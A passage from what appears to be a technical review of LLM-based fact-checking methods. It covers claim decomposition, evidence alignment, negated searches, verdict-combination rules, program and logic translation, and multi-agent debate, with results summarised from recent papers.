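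$$S \Rightarrow c_i \text{ for every } i$$
$$c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_n \Rightarrow S$$

The first condition fails when the splitter adds or changes something, as in the World Bank example, and the second fails when it leaves something out. The lists of parts for the supplement claim in the first table fail the second condition, because all the parts can be true while the claim is false. A natural language inference model can check both conditions before the system searches for evidence.

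A split that passes can still lose an implication. The sentence about the fight with Marilyn follows logically from its two halves, but splitting it removes the implied order of events. To catch such cases, a builder can flag claims that contain words like "so", "because", "after", "despite" and "only", or "and" when it joins two events, and check that at least one part keeps the connection.

The whole claim is also worth checking alongside its parts. When Song and colleagues provided all the comments in a review at once, GPT-5.5 scored 67.8% on whole comments and the splitting system scored 69.0%. Averaging their rankings gave 71.5%, which suggests that the two methods made different mistakes. If a verifier supports every part but refutes the whole, the first thing to check is whether the splitter dropped a relation.

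## Matching evidence to each part

Checking part of a claim is easier than checking the whole only if the verifier can find the evidence for that part. Suppose a system searches once, using the full supplement claim, and collects the study, six news stories about it and the ministry's web page. It then splits the claim and checks each part against all eight documents. The verifier still has to find the one sentence that matters, but now for every part. Most of the text concerns other parts of the claim, and some is on the right subject but doesn't show whether the part is true.

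### Aligned and repeated evidence

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues tested how much this matters using 399 complex claims from PHEME, a collection of rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. GPT-3.5 split the claims into 1,169 sub-claims using FActScore's method, and the researchers checked these by hand. The evidence came from news articles published within two days of each event.

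Three PhD students labelled the sub-claims true, false or unverified and marked the smallest set of sentences that justified each label. Their agreement on a set of 300 sub-claims, corrected for chance, was 0.81 out of 1.

According to one rumour, a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The collected articles repeatedly describe the crash in slightly different words. The marked evidence for the sub-claim about the 148 people is a single sentence, which gives the number on board as "144 passengers and six crew".

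The researchers gave Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, each claim in three arrangements:

- **not split:** the whole claim with all its articles;
- **repeated evidence:** a list of sub-claims, with the same articles repeated after each one;
- **aligned evidence:** a list of sub-claims, each followed only by the sentences marked for it.

The model had to call the whole claim true or false. In the main comparison, the prompts with sub-claims also included the annotators' correct label for each sub-claim. Other versions left the labels out or used labels that Qwen3-14B predicted.

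| Evidence | Sub-claim labels in the prompt | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not split | None | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| Repeated | Correct | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| Aligned | Correct | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| Repeated | None | 0.581 | 0.626 |
| Aligned | None | 0.549 | 0.622 |
| Repeated | Predicted | 0.434 | 0.441 |
| Aligned | Predicted | 0.596 | 0.643 |

With correct labels, aligned evidence raised F1 by 0.0625 and balanced accuracy by 0.0486 compared with the unsplit claim. Repeated evidence raised them by only 0.0229 and 0.0045, and either gain could be due to chance.

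The advantage of aligned evidence disappeared without correct labels, which a real system doesn't have. F1 was then slightly lower than for the unsplit claim, and balanced accuracy was slightly higher. But the labels alone can't explain the whole gain, because they added 0.078 to F1 with aligned evidence and only 0.006 with repeated evidence. The model seems to have needed both the labels and the short passages.

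Prompt length may explain part of the problem with repeated evidence. The researchers allowed 40,960 tokens for those prompts and 16,384 for the aligned ones, and cut off anything longer. A system that checks each part in its own prompt would avoid most of this problem. The researchers also didn't test the unsplit claim with only the marked sentences, so we can't tell whether the benefit came from matching sentences to parts or from removing irrelevant text.

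Akhter and colleagues repeated the test on two datasets that have no marked sentences, so they could only use repeated evidence without labels. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which have six to ten sources each, splitting lowered F1 by 0.0672. On 163 claims from COVID-Fact, which have one source each, splitting made no clear difference. These results fit the idea that splitting does more damage when more text is repeated, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

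### Abstaining and guessing wrongly

The tests with predicted labels are closer to real use. With aligned evidence, using Qwen's own labels instead of the correct ones lowered F1 by only 0.03. With repeated evidence, balanced accuracy fell to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The model may have followed the wrong labels because the evidence that could have corrected them was hard to find in the articles.

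The researchers also used labels from a graph neural network, a smaller trained model that represents tweets and articles as connected points. The network was much worse than Qwen at judging sub-claims, but Qwen judged whole claims about as well with the network's labels as with its own.

| | Qwen3-14B | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 on sub-claims | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Sub-claims it called unverified | 15.8% | 35.0% |
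| Accuracy when it chose true or false | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| False sub-claims it caught | 31.4% | 3.9% |
| Macro-F1 on whole claims, aligned evidence | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Macro-F1 on whole claims, repeated evidence | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Akhter and colleagues reasonably conclude that abstaining does less damage than guessing wrongly. Suppose a verifier can't determine whether the ministry acted because of the study. If it labels that part "not enough evidence", the system can search again for evidence on it. If it wrongly labels it "supported", every part of the supplement claim appears supported and the false claim passes.

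The numbers are weaker support than the argument. The test set had only 240 sub-claims, from roughly 80 claims, and the graph network's score with aligned evidence varied widely between runs. The two models also differ in more than how often they abstain, so a cleaner test would take one model's predictions, change the wrong ones to "unverified", and measure the effect on whole claims. A verifier that misses 96% of false sub-claims is also no use as a fact-checker, even if its labels do little harm.

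A system can also abstain too often. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence for 215 claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted. Depending on the model, the system returned "not enough information" for 8% to 38% of these claims.

### Searching for what the claim leaves out

In the PHEME tests, people had already found the evidence, but a working system has to search for it. Searching separately for each part doesn't guarantee success. Hu and colleagues did this, and splitting still lowered about half of their scores.

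A search phrased like the claim tends to return pages that repeat it. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a claim that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, broke election rules by addressing a rally in Howrah on April 6. A search for those words will mostly find reports of the rally. But the verdict depends on when Howrah voted, which the claim doesn't mention. Howrah voted on April 10, so the rally took place before the 48-hour ban on campaigning began. Better searches include "election in Howrah 2021" and "locations of Howrah voting".

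The researchers had GPT-3.5 write searches like these for about 15,000 claims involving numbers or dates. A small trained model scored a macro-F1 of 50.7 when it saw only the claims, 59.1 with the evidence from these searches, and 62.9 with the fact-checkers' own articles. The 59.1 overstates how well a real system would do, because GPT-3.5 had read the fact-checkers' articles before writing the searches, while a real system would have to work out for itself that the voting date matters.

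Agents that choose their own searches can also keep reusing the wording they start with. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 43.5 points when a wrong answer was suggested before the search. One model, Luna, repeated the wording of the suggested answer in its searches and more often retrieved pages that favoured that answer. The test's search engine ranked pages by how well they matched the search words, so the retrieved pages may not reflect any preference in the model. Either way, this is a problem for fact-checking, because the claim being checked is itself a suggested answer.

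The next table lists possible searches for the supplement claim, with guessed results, to illustrate how much the wording of a search could matter.

| Search | Likely results | Finds the 2018 date? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole claim | Stories and blogs that repeat it | Probably not |
| The whole claim with "not" added | Mostly the same pages | Probably not |
| "health ministry recommends supplement" | The ministry's current page, among others | Perhaps |
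| "when did the health ministry first recommend the supplement" | The ministry's page or its 2018 announcement | Probably |
| "health ministry supplement recommendation", limited to pages from before 2021 | The 2018 announcement and reports of it | Probably |

The last search is useful even if no page gives the exact date, because any page from before 2021 that mentions the recommendation shows that the study can't have caused it. V and colleagues also use a date limit, but to exclude evidence published after the claim.

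A system can retrieve the right page and then discard it. Pavlíček and colleagues gave their verifier at most eight passages, chosen by comparing everything found so far with the original claim. A new passage could therefore push out one needed to check the claim. "We have recommended this supplement since 2018" mentions neither the study nor blood pressure, so it might rank low against the whole supplement claim. It would rank higher against the question of when the recommendation began. The system should then attach the sentence to both the sub-claim that the ministry recommends the supplement and the sub-claim that it does so because of the study. Checking the second also requires the study's date.

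Searching more doesn't necessarily help. When Pavlíček and colleagues moved from small collections of annotated evidence to full ones, including 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points. An agent that chose its own searches made nearly nine model calls per claim, but on 714 new Wikipedia claims it was 1.5 points less accurate than a single search, a difference that could be due to chance. All of these tests used one 9-billion-parameter model, so a stronger agent might gain more.

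On the Wikipedia claims, almost all the lost accuracy came from claims labelled "not enough information". On FEVER, the system got 24 of 34 such claims right with the small collection and 6 with the full one. The full collection had passages on the right subject, and the verifier reached a verdict from them. The researchers didn't check whether those verdicts were justified, and some may have been, but this looks much like DeBERTa's trouble with related but indecisive evidence.

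### Searching for the claim and its negation

A system can also search for the opposite of the claim. Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, do this in six steps:

1. A Mistral model writes a negated version of the claim.
2. The system searches Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google for both versions.
3. From each document, it keeps the sentences most similar to the version that found it.
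4. It removes sentences that both searches returned.
5. It ranks the rest by similarity to the original claim and keeps the top few from each source.
6. A language model reads the evidence and picks a verdict.

Biswas and Uzuner tested five models on four datasets, using each source separately. Adding the negated search raised accuracy in 44 of 60 comparisons and lowered it in 15. One of the losses is probably a misprint, because its four scores are identical to those for another dataset. With Google, accuracy rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, by an average of 1.7 points. They describe typical gains of 2% to 10%, but those are relative. Their largest example, 10.4%, is a rise from 55.0% to 60.7%.

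So the method seems to help a little. The experiment can't show that the negation is responsible, because it didn't compare the method with a second search that merely reworded the claim.

Some of the sample negations don't contradict the original claims. "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" became "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine", and both could be true. The claim that 5% of perinatal deaths are due to low birth weight became the claim that 95% are not due to it, which means the same thing.

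The fourth step is also risky because the paper's formula removes both copies of any sentence that both searches find. Searches for "the ministry recommends the supplement" and "the ministry does not recommend the supplement" might both return the sentence with the 2018 date, and the system would then delete it. Keeping one copy would be safer.

Adding "not" to a query may barely change the results. van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, tested search models on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". A model passes a pair if it ranks the right document first for both matching queries, which random ranking achieves 25% of the time. In the original NevIR study, most search models scored at or below that level. Language models that reorder a list of results did better, but still worse than people.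 A safer query therefore describes what would be true if the claim were false, such as "ministry withdraws supplement recommendation" or "supplement recommended since 2018".

Searching for both sides can produce lopsided evidence if the model refuses to argue for one of them. In one experiment, Bakke and Heggelund had Llama 3.1 write slanted documents to guide the search. The model refused at least once for 94 of 500 claims when asked to support them, but for only 2 when asked to refute them.

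### When sources disagree

Combining sources adds disagreements as well as evidence. When Biswas and Uzuner merged all three sources, accuracy was higher than with the best single source in 10 of 20 comparisons. The biggest gain was 13 points, for Llama 405B on AVeriTeC. But on LIAR, a set of political claims, merging lowered every model's accuracy by about 10 points compared with using Google alone. PubMed contains little about politics, and its sentences probably distracted the models from more useful ones.

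The method measures disagreement by having the model judge the claim separately with each source and recording the log-probability of the verdict it chooses. A small spread between these scores counts as agreement, even when the verdicts are opposite. If the model answers "refuted" with probability 0.9 from the ministry's page and "supported" with probability 0.9 from a news site, both scores are −0.11 and the spread is zero. A system should compare the verdicts before comparing the confidence.

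Some disagreements disappear when the system checks dates. If the ministry has withdrawn its recommendation, the later page decides what it recommends now.

Other disagreements require the system to weigh one source against another. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, have GPT-4o rate each piece of evidence from 0 to 1 on four qualities: how directly it addresses the claim ($d$), how well details such as names and dates fit ($a$), how reliable the source is ($l$), and how much factual content it has ($u$). Text that only repeats a rumour should get a low score for content. The weight of each piece is the average:

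$$q = \tfrac{1}{4}(d + a + l + u)$$

The system adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total, so copies can still outweigh a better source. Suppose three blogs state that the ministry acted because of the study, and each scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, for a weight of 0.5. Their total of 1.5 exceeds that of a ministry page with a perfect score of 1. CoVer has a later check that could reject the blogs for only repeating a claim, but if they all copied the same press release, it would be simpler to count them once. *GPE* (2026) includes avoiding retellings from the same origin in its instructions for collecting evidence, and *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) includes criteria for whether sources are independent in its guidelines for fact-checking agents.

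CoVer's results are mixed. On X posts with conflicting user notes, its accuracy was 86.0%, against 82.8% for the best competing method, but its balanced accuracy was 64.5%, against 76.1%. About four in five of these posts were labelled refuted, and CoVer defaults to "refuted" when the totals tie or the evidence is insufficient. On CONFACT, a set of claims with conflicting web evidence, it beat the other methods on both measures.

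If credible sources still disagree, the system should show both sides and use the verdict for conflicting evidence, which *OpenFC* (2026) distinguishes from "not enough information". The two verdicts call for different responses because another search may supply missing evidence but can't make credible sources agree.

A verifier may lose little accuracy by declining to choose a side when the evidence conflicts. In one test, Pavlíček and colleagues used a rule that withdrew verdicts when the verifier handled conflicting passages inconsistently, for example by choosing a side after rating passages as pointing both ways. Across 293 claims, the rule withdrew only five verdicts, all of which were wrong.

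## Combining the parts into one verdict

Once a verifier has checked every part of a claim, the system needs a rule for turning the results into one verdict. The choice of rule can reverse the verdict. Suppose the verifier scores each part from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence supports it, and the three parts of a claim score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as supported, five possible rules give these results:

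| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All parts must hold | One part fails | Not supported |
| Lowest score | 0.1 | Not supported |
| Majority | Two of three parts pass | Supported |
| Average | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.63 | Supported |
| Harmonic mean | 3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) ≈ 0.25 | Not supported |

A claim that joins its parts with "and" is true only if every part is true. The majority and the average instead measure how much of the text is true. That is useful for a long chatbot answer but a poor way to judge a sentence, because many false claims surround one false detail with true ones. Even if a splitter keeps "because of the study" as a part of the supplement claim, three of the four parts are true, so the claim would pass by majority and probably by average.

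The harmonic mean is stricter because one low score pulls it down sharply, but this effect weakens as the list grows. Nine parts at 0.9 and one at 0.1 have a harmonic mean of exactly 0.5, which is just enough to pass.

With three possible labels, the strict rule also has to handle missing evidence. *LOREN* (2020), a system that checks the individual phrases of a claim, rejects the claim if the evidence refutes any part. It returns "not enough evidence" only if no part is refuted and at least one is unresolved. If a system can't find the 2021 study but does find that the recommendation dates from 2018, it can therefore refute the supplement claim even though one part is unresolved.

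The strict rule works only for claims whose parts are joined by "and". The claim "the ministry or the heart association recommends the supplement" is true even if only one of them recommends it.

### How errors add up

The strict rule rejects a true claim if the verifier makes a mistake on any part of it. Suppose a verifier accepts a true part 95% of the time and catches a false part 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. The table shows the results under the strict rule if each false claim has exactly one false part.

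| Number of parts | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 88% |
| 4 | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 9 | 63% | 87% | 75% |

The figures for true claims are $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$ and $0.95^9 \approx 0.63$. The verifier rejects more false claims as the number of parts grows, but only because it has more chances to reject a true part by mistake. With nine parts, it rejects 87% of false claims, and about 7 of those 87 percentage points come from claims where it missed the false part and wrongly rejected a true one.

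This helps explain why GPT-4o-mini recognised only 17% of the supported chatbot answers that Hu and colleagues had split into an average of 58 parts each. If errors were independent and every part had to pass, a verifier that accepted 97% of the true parts would still recognise only about 17% of such answers.

In practice, errors on the parts of a claim are correlated, because one missing document can cause mistakes on several of them. This concentrates the errors in fewer claims, so the share of true nine-part claims that pass would lie between 63% and 95%.

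Switching to a majority rule would solve the problem with true claims but create a worse one with false claims. In the nine-part example, the system would accept nearly every true claim, but also nearly every false one, because eight of a false claim's nine parts are true.

The system could also check each rejected part again and count it as false only if it fails twice. If the two checks were independent, 98% of true nine-part claims would pass, but the system would catch only 64% of false parts instead of 80%. Using the same model and evidence twice would help less, because the model would probably repeat its mistakes. Searching for new evidence on the rejected part makes more sense.

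More elaborate arithmetic doesn't make up for a bad verifier. *FactReasoner* (2025) builds a graph of which passages support or contradict each part, and uses it to estimate the probability that each part is supported. When a small BERT-style model labelled the relations, one version of the system counted 10 parts as supported and 16 as contradicted. With Llama-3.1-70B as the labeller, it counted 19 as supported and 2 as contradicted, and its F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.83.

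### Which rule did CREDENCE use?

The results in *CREDENCE* (June 2026) are hard to interpret, partly because the paper describes two different rules. The study used Qwen3-8B to split claims and a fine-tuned version of the same model to verify them, and it kept only claims with a decisive label. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Whole claim | Split by CREDENCE | Split by FActScore's method |
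|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| PubHealth | 68.8 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1 | 67.0 | 58.3 |
| SciFact | 54.1 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| CovidFact | 69.1 | 71.2 | 49.4 |

The researchers first describe the experiment's verdict as the most common label among the parts. Later in the same section, they write that they did not use a majority vote, and they give the strict three-label rule instead.

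The paper's main example gets the correct verdict only under the strict rule. The claim is that the gene variant APOE4 has two effects on proteins in neurons and causes certain neurons to degenerate. The verifier supported the two protein effects and refuted the degeneration, so a majority vote would support the claim, while the strict rule refutes it. The strict rule therefore probably produced the paper's results, but the paper does not settle this.

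The strict rule matters most for the largest gain, which was on SciFact. Of the 188 SciFact claims, 124 were false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 66%. The verifier scored lower than 66% when it checked whole claims. Splitting claims under the strict rule produces more refutations, which could raise accuracy on this dataset to about 66% even if the extra refutations were random, but random refutations can't explain the rest of the rise to 79.9%.

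Separating bundled assertions doesn't fully explain the rise either. Only 12% of the SciFact claims use conjunctions to join assertions, but accuracy rose by almost 26 points. Some claims may combine assertions without a conjunction, and rewriting a claim may have made it easier to verify. Running both rules on the same sub-verdicts and reporting balanced accuracy would show how much of the gain came from the rule.

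Neither rule would help with the supplement claim, because its false part is the causal link, and the system drops that link before combining the parts. The prompt in *CREDENCE* instructs the model to split "A so B" into "A" and "B", and to do the same with "because".

### Writing the combination as a program

A system can also write a separate rule for each claim. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents ProgramFC, which turns a claim into a short program. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, writes the program after seeing 20 examples. FLAN-T5, a smaller model, then carries out the steps. The program can use three functions, which answer a question, verify a simple statement, and combine earlier results using "and", "or" and "not".

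One of the paper's examples is the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada:

| Step | Function | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify | Cameron was born in Canada | True |
| 2 | Question | Who directed *Interstellar*? | Christopher Nolan |
| 3 | Verify | Christopher Nolan was born in Canada | False |
| 4 | Predict | Step 1 and step 3 | False |

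The name found in step 2 becomes part of the statement in step 3, which helps the system search for Nolan's birthplace. A plain list of sub-claims can't include Nolan's name, because the original claim doesn't contain it.

ProgramFC can write five programs for each claim and decide the final verdict by majority vote. Voting makes sense here because all five programs try to answer the same question, whereas the parts of a claim are different questions.

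Pan and colleagues tested ProgramFC on HoVer and FEVEROUS, two sets of complex Wikipedia claims. They grouped the HoVer claims by how many steps ("hops") it takes to check them. The table gives macro-F1 when the system received the correct evidence.

| Claims | FLAN-T5 on the whole claim | One program | Five programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer, two hops | 73.7 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| HoVer, three hops | 65.7 | 66.1 | 68.5 |
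| HoVer, four hops | 58.1 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| FEVEROUS | 90.8 | 91.8 | 92.7 |

ProgramFC's reported relative improvement over FLAN-T5 averages 6.0%, or 3.8 points, and reaches 14.9%, or 8.7 points, on four-hop claims. A single program gained less than half a point on two-hop and three-hop claims, so most of the improvement there came from voting. FLAN-T5 judged whole claims without voting, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. ProgramFC also took four to five times as long to run.

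The four-hop result is more convincing, since one program alone added 7.6 points. On these claims, an 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5 following programs did about as well as an 11-billion-parameter version judging each claim whole. That fits the earlier evidence that splitting claims helps most when a capable model splits them and a weak one verifies the parts. All these models are old, and a current verifier might need the help less.

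Many of ProgramFC's errors came from faulty programs. Annotators examined 300 claims that it had misjudged, 100 each with two, three and four hops. None of the programs had a syntax error, but the content was wrong in 29% of the two-hop cases, 38% of the three-hop cases and 77% of the four-hop cases. In the rest, the program was right and FLAN-T5 made a mistake in carrying it out.

In one four-hop case, the claim placed a ghost town called Emery near a city that lies close to the Ohio Turnpike. The program looked up a city near Emery and the city near the turnpike, then checked whether those two cities were near each other. It should have checked whether Emery was near the second city. A reader can find this mistake in the program, which is an advantage over seeing only a verdict.

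Programs are harder to write when a claim leaves a step unstated. Pan and colleagues give the example "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop". Checking it requires finding out when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented. In preliminary tests, Codex struggled with claims like this. Similarly, the program for the supplement claim must find out when the ministry first recommended the supplement.

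### Translating claims into logic

Other systems translate the claim into a formula and pass it to a solver, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules. The usual language is first-order logic, which adds phrases like "there is some $x$" to "and", "or" and "not". The claim about Cameron and the director becomes

$$\text{Born}(\text{Cameron}, \text{Canada}) \wedge \exists x\,\big(\text{Directed}(x, \text{Interstellar}) \wedge \text{Born}(x, \text{Canada})\big)$$

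The part after $\exists x$ means that someone born in Canada directed *Interstellar*. The claim is supported if the solver can derive the formula from the evidence, and refuted if it can derive the formula's negation.

Suppose the evidence states that Cameron was born in Canada, that Nolan directed *Interstellar* and that Nolan was born in England. The solver can't prove or refute the claim from these facts alone. To refute it, the solver also needs premises stating that the film had no other director and that nobody born in England was born in Canada. People make these assumptions without noticing, but a solver can't use them unless they are stated explicitly.

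If they are missing, the right verdict is "not enough evidence". A system that treats every unproved claim as false would correctly refute this claim, but for a bad reason. Kekatos and colleagues observe in their September 2026 survey of formal methods that systems that search knowledge graphs routinely make this mistake by treating the absence of a supporting path as evidence that a claim is false.

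Formal proofs are attractive because someone else can check them with a different program. This works well for arithmetic. The survey describes VeriFin, which uses a solver to check financial claims against company filings. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. This result doesn't show how many correct claims VeriFin rejected.

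A proof guarantees only that the formula follows from the evidence, so if the claim is mistranslated, the proof can be valid but prove something else. Kekatos and colleagues call the result a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it passes checks that a verdict alone would fail.

Even a short claim can be mistranslated in many ways. One of the survey's examples is "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025." If the rate went from 5.0% to 4.5%, it fell by 10% of its earlier value but by only half a percentage point. The translator also has to choose a population, a measure of unemployment and a version of the official data, because the sentence doesn't specify them.

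Nobody seems to know how often such translation errors happen in fact-checking. Kekatos and colleagues found a study of them in legal reasoning but none in fact-checking. ProgramFC's error counts are a partial substitute, but they cover only claims with wrong verdicts, so they leave out wrong programs that gave the right verdict by luck.

The survey also found no accepted criterion for whether splitting a claim preserves its truth. The two logical conditions given earlier for a faithful split are a reasonable candidate, but a language model usually has to test them, so the guarantee depends on how accurately that model does so.

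The survey describes ProoFVer, which avoids translation by working directly with the words of the sentence. It compares a claim with the evidence through a series of small substitutions and labels the logical relation in each. The verdict follows mechanically from the labels, so the proof is a faithful account of how the system reached it. ProoFVer scored 13.2 points higher than the next best model on claims altered to reverse the expected answer.

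*LoReFact* (Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Kekatos and colleagues discuss, more directly addresses the supplement claim's flaw. It scores the facts in a claim separately from the logical structure that connects them, because current systems tend to ignore how facts depend on one another. The supplement claim would score well on its facts but badly on its structure. *LoReFact* provides data and a scoring method, but it doesn't provide a proof that a second program could check.

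Most other benchmarks give no credit for a valid proof, which may be one reason formal methods are still used only to a limited extent. Of the 121 works in the survey, 30 apply these methods directly to fact-checking and related problems, while 57 offer methods from other fields that researchers could adapt.

### When the sub-verdicts contradict each other

Contradictory answers from a language model also cause a problem for formal logic. Under classical rules, a solver given both a sub-claim and its negation could prove any claim.

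Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use a logic in which a contradiction doesn't spread. Their system asks a language model two separate questions about each simple statement, whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it:

| | Can refute | Cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Can verify** | Contradictory | True |
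| **Cannot verify** | False | Unknown |

The model could neither confirm nor refute the statement that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because there are different views about who discovered America. A system that asked only "Is this true?" might have recorded the statement as false.

Asking both questions raised macro-F1 by about 6 points on two sets of factual questions. The system also abstained more often, so some of the gain may come from skipping hard questions. In a demonstration, the system found 92 contradictions among 940 statements about the safety of medicines, 712 of which it had inferred. One contradiction involved the inference that opioids are not addictive. The contradictions did not spread to the other statements, which remained usable.

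The model answers from memory in these tests. A fact-checker would have to ask both questions about the retrieved evidence. Otherwise, its verdicts would be logically consistent but only superficially verified.

### Sound claims that still mislead

Even with a perfect translation and a perfect solver, a system can approve a claim that leaves readers with a false belief. In an example from Chan and colleagues, the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%, but the system can approve the claim that tariffs will go up 10% for either France or some other European countries.

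The claim follows logically, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. But people who hear "A or B" usually take both to be possible. They will conclude that tariffs might rise for other countries, and nothing in the evidence supports that.

The same verified fact also implies "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%," because in standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its second half is true. But readers will probably conclude that a cut in interest rates would prevent the increase.

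The original supplement claim is not an example of this, because its "so" makes it false. A small change turns it into one:

> A 2021 study of 40 people found that the supplement lowers blood pressure, and the health ministry now recommends it.

Both halves are true, so a logic-based system should support this version. Many readers will still assume that the study came first and led to the recommendation. Someone who wanted to mislead people could get past the system by changing one word.

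Chan and colleagues propose "claim expansion" to catch such cases. A language model lists what readers are likely to infer from a claim, and the system checks each inference with formal logic. The claim's score is the share of inferences that pass. For the new supplement claim, the model might list these:

| Likely inference | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| The study tested the supplement on people | Yes |
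| The study found an effect on blood pressure | Yes |
| The recommendation is still in force | Yes |
| The recommendation began after the study | No |
| The study led to the recommendation | No |

The score is 3 out of 5, or 0.6, so the claim would pass at a threshold of 0.5. The proposal has the same weakness as averaging sub-verdicts, since a false implication can be outweighed if the model lists enough harmless ones. Flagging a claim for any failed inference would avoid this, but one far-fetched inference could get an honest claim flagged. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models may generate inferences that are irrelevant or reflect social prejudice, and suggest giving less weight to those the model has low confidence in. Their paper contains no experiment, so it's unclear how well any of this would work.

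They also answer three objections. One is that a system could keep logical soundness and add a second test. They reply that requiring both would reject reasonable inferences, because many of these aren't logically valid. For example, people sensibly infer from "it is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates" that the Fed might not, although this doesn't follow in standard logic.

That reply also counts against their own proposal. If the claim is that the Fed may raise rates, claim expansion would list "the Fed may not raise rates" as an inference, fail to prove it, and lower the score of a good claim. Lowering the score only for inferences that the evidence contradicts would solve this and still catch the supplement claim. But it would miss the tariff example, where the evidence doesn't cover other countries.

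Another objection is that people who spread misinformation don't bother with logically sound compound sentences, since a simple false statement is often more persuasive. Chan and colleagues respond that language models could learn to produce whatever gets past a filter. This is plausible, but they cite no examples. Kekatos and colleagues accept the broader argument as a limit on formal methods, but consider it less serious for arithmetic claims, which depend less on how readers interpret the wording.

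The last objection is that the system could show users its proof and let them decide. Chan and colleagues doubt that many users would read it or notice what was wrong. In the supplement example, users would find no error in the proof, because it would consist of two true statements joined by "and" and would not mention the year 2018.

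## Having models debate a claim

In a multi-agent debate, several instances of a language model argue over a claim, usually with one side defending it and the other attacking it. Another instance, the judge, reads the exchange and decides the outcome. One participant has the job of asking questions such as when the ministry's recommendation began, which nothing in a formal proof would lead a system to ask.

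### Why an opponent might help

A model that checks a claim alone may stop at the first evidence that seems to settle it. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that New Zealand's abortion law doesn't require medical support for a baby born alive after an abortion. Two single-model systems supported the claim because lawmakers had rejected amendments that would have added this duty. In a debate, the side attacking the claim cited a passage in which the Act already imposes the duty, and argued that lawmakers had rejected the amendments as redundant. The judge correctly refuted the claim.

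The single models had overlooked that passage. The opponent found it because its task was to look for evidence against the claim, which is how a debate could reduce superficial verification.

A debate could also expose contradictions. Han and colleagues propose Debate-to-Detect as a remedy for both failures, and its rebuttal prompt includes an instruction to look for logical inconsistencies in the other side's argument. Suppose the side defending the supplement claim argues that the ministry acted on the 2021 study, but also mentions that doctors have followed the ministry's advice since 2018. The opponent can point out that the study can't have caused a recommendation that already existed. This works only within one debate, so if a claim and its negation go to separate debates, both could be judged true.

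A model could criticise its own answer instead of debating, but *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that this often fails to correct mistakes, a problem researchers call "degeneration of thought". Human fact-checkers bring in other people for the same reason. The debate system in *Debating Truth* imitates PolitiFact's "star chamber" sessions, in which a panel of fact-checkers looks for flaws in one another's assessments.

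There are also reasons to expect little from a debate between models. The debaters are usually copies of one model, so they have the same gaps in knowledge. One side has to argue for the wrong answer as well as it can, and may convince the judge. If the system retrieves no documents, the two sides can only argue from memory.

### Debate-to-Detect

Debate-to-Detect uses 14 instances of GPT-4o, eight as debaters and six as judges. It handles a news item in five steps:

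1. The model names the item's topic, such as politics or health.
2. It writes a short professional profile for each debater. One sample profile describes a public health expert with more than 15 years of experience.
3. Two teams of four debate the item. One team always argues that it is real and the other that it is fake. They give opening statements, rebut each other, debate freely and make closing statements. Before each turn, the debater receives a summary of the argument so far.
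4. One judge writes a neutral summary of the debate.
5. Each of the other five judges scores the teams on one quality: factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity or ethics. The judge divides seven points between the teams, and the team with the higher total wins.

The paper's main example is the claim that drinking high-proof liquor can prevent COVID-19. The team defending it opened with anecdotes and a misquoted doctor. The other team answered with epidemiology, then cited the doctor's original interview. The defenders then attacked the credibility of the mainstream media. Later they brought up traditional Chinese spirits, and their opponents replied with the World Health Organization's figures on how much alcohol it takes to inactivate the virus.

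The table gives the judges' scores for this debate, then invented scores for another. In each pair, the score for "real" comes first.

| Quality | Liquor claim | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2 : 5 | 2 : 5 |
| Source reliability | 1 : 6 | 4 : 3 |
| Reasoning | 2 : 5 | 4 : 3 |
| Clarity | 3 : 4 | 4 : 3 |
| Ethics | 2 : 5 | 4 : 3 |
| Total | 10 : 25 | 18 : 17 |

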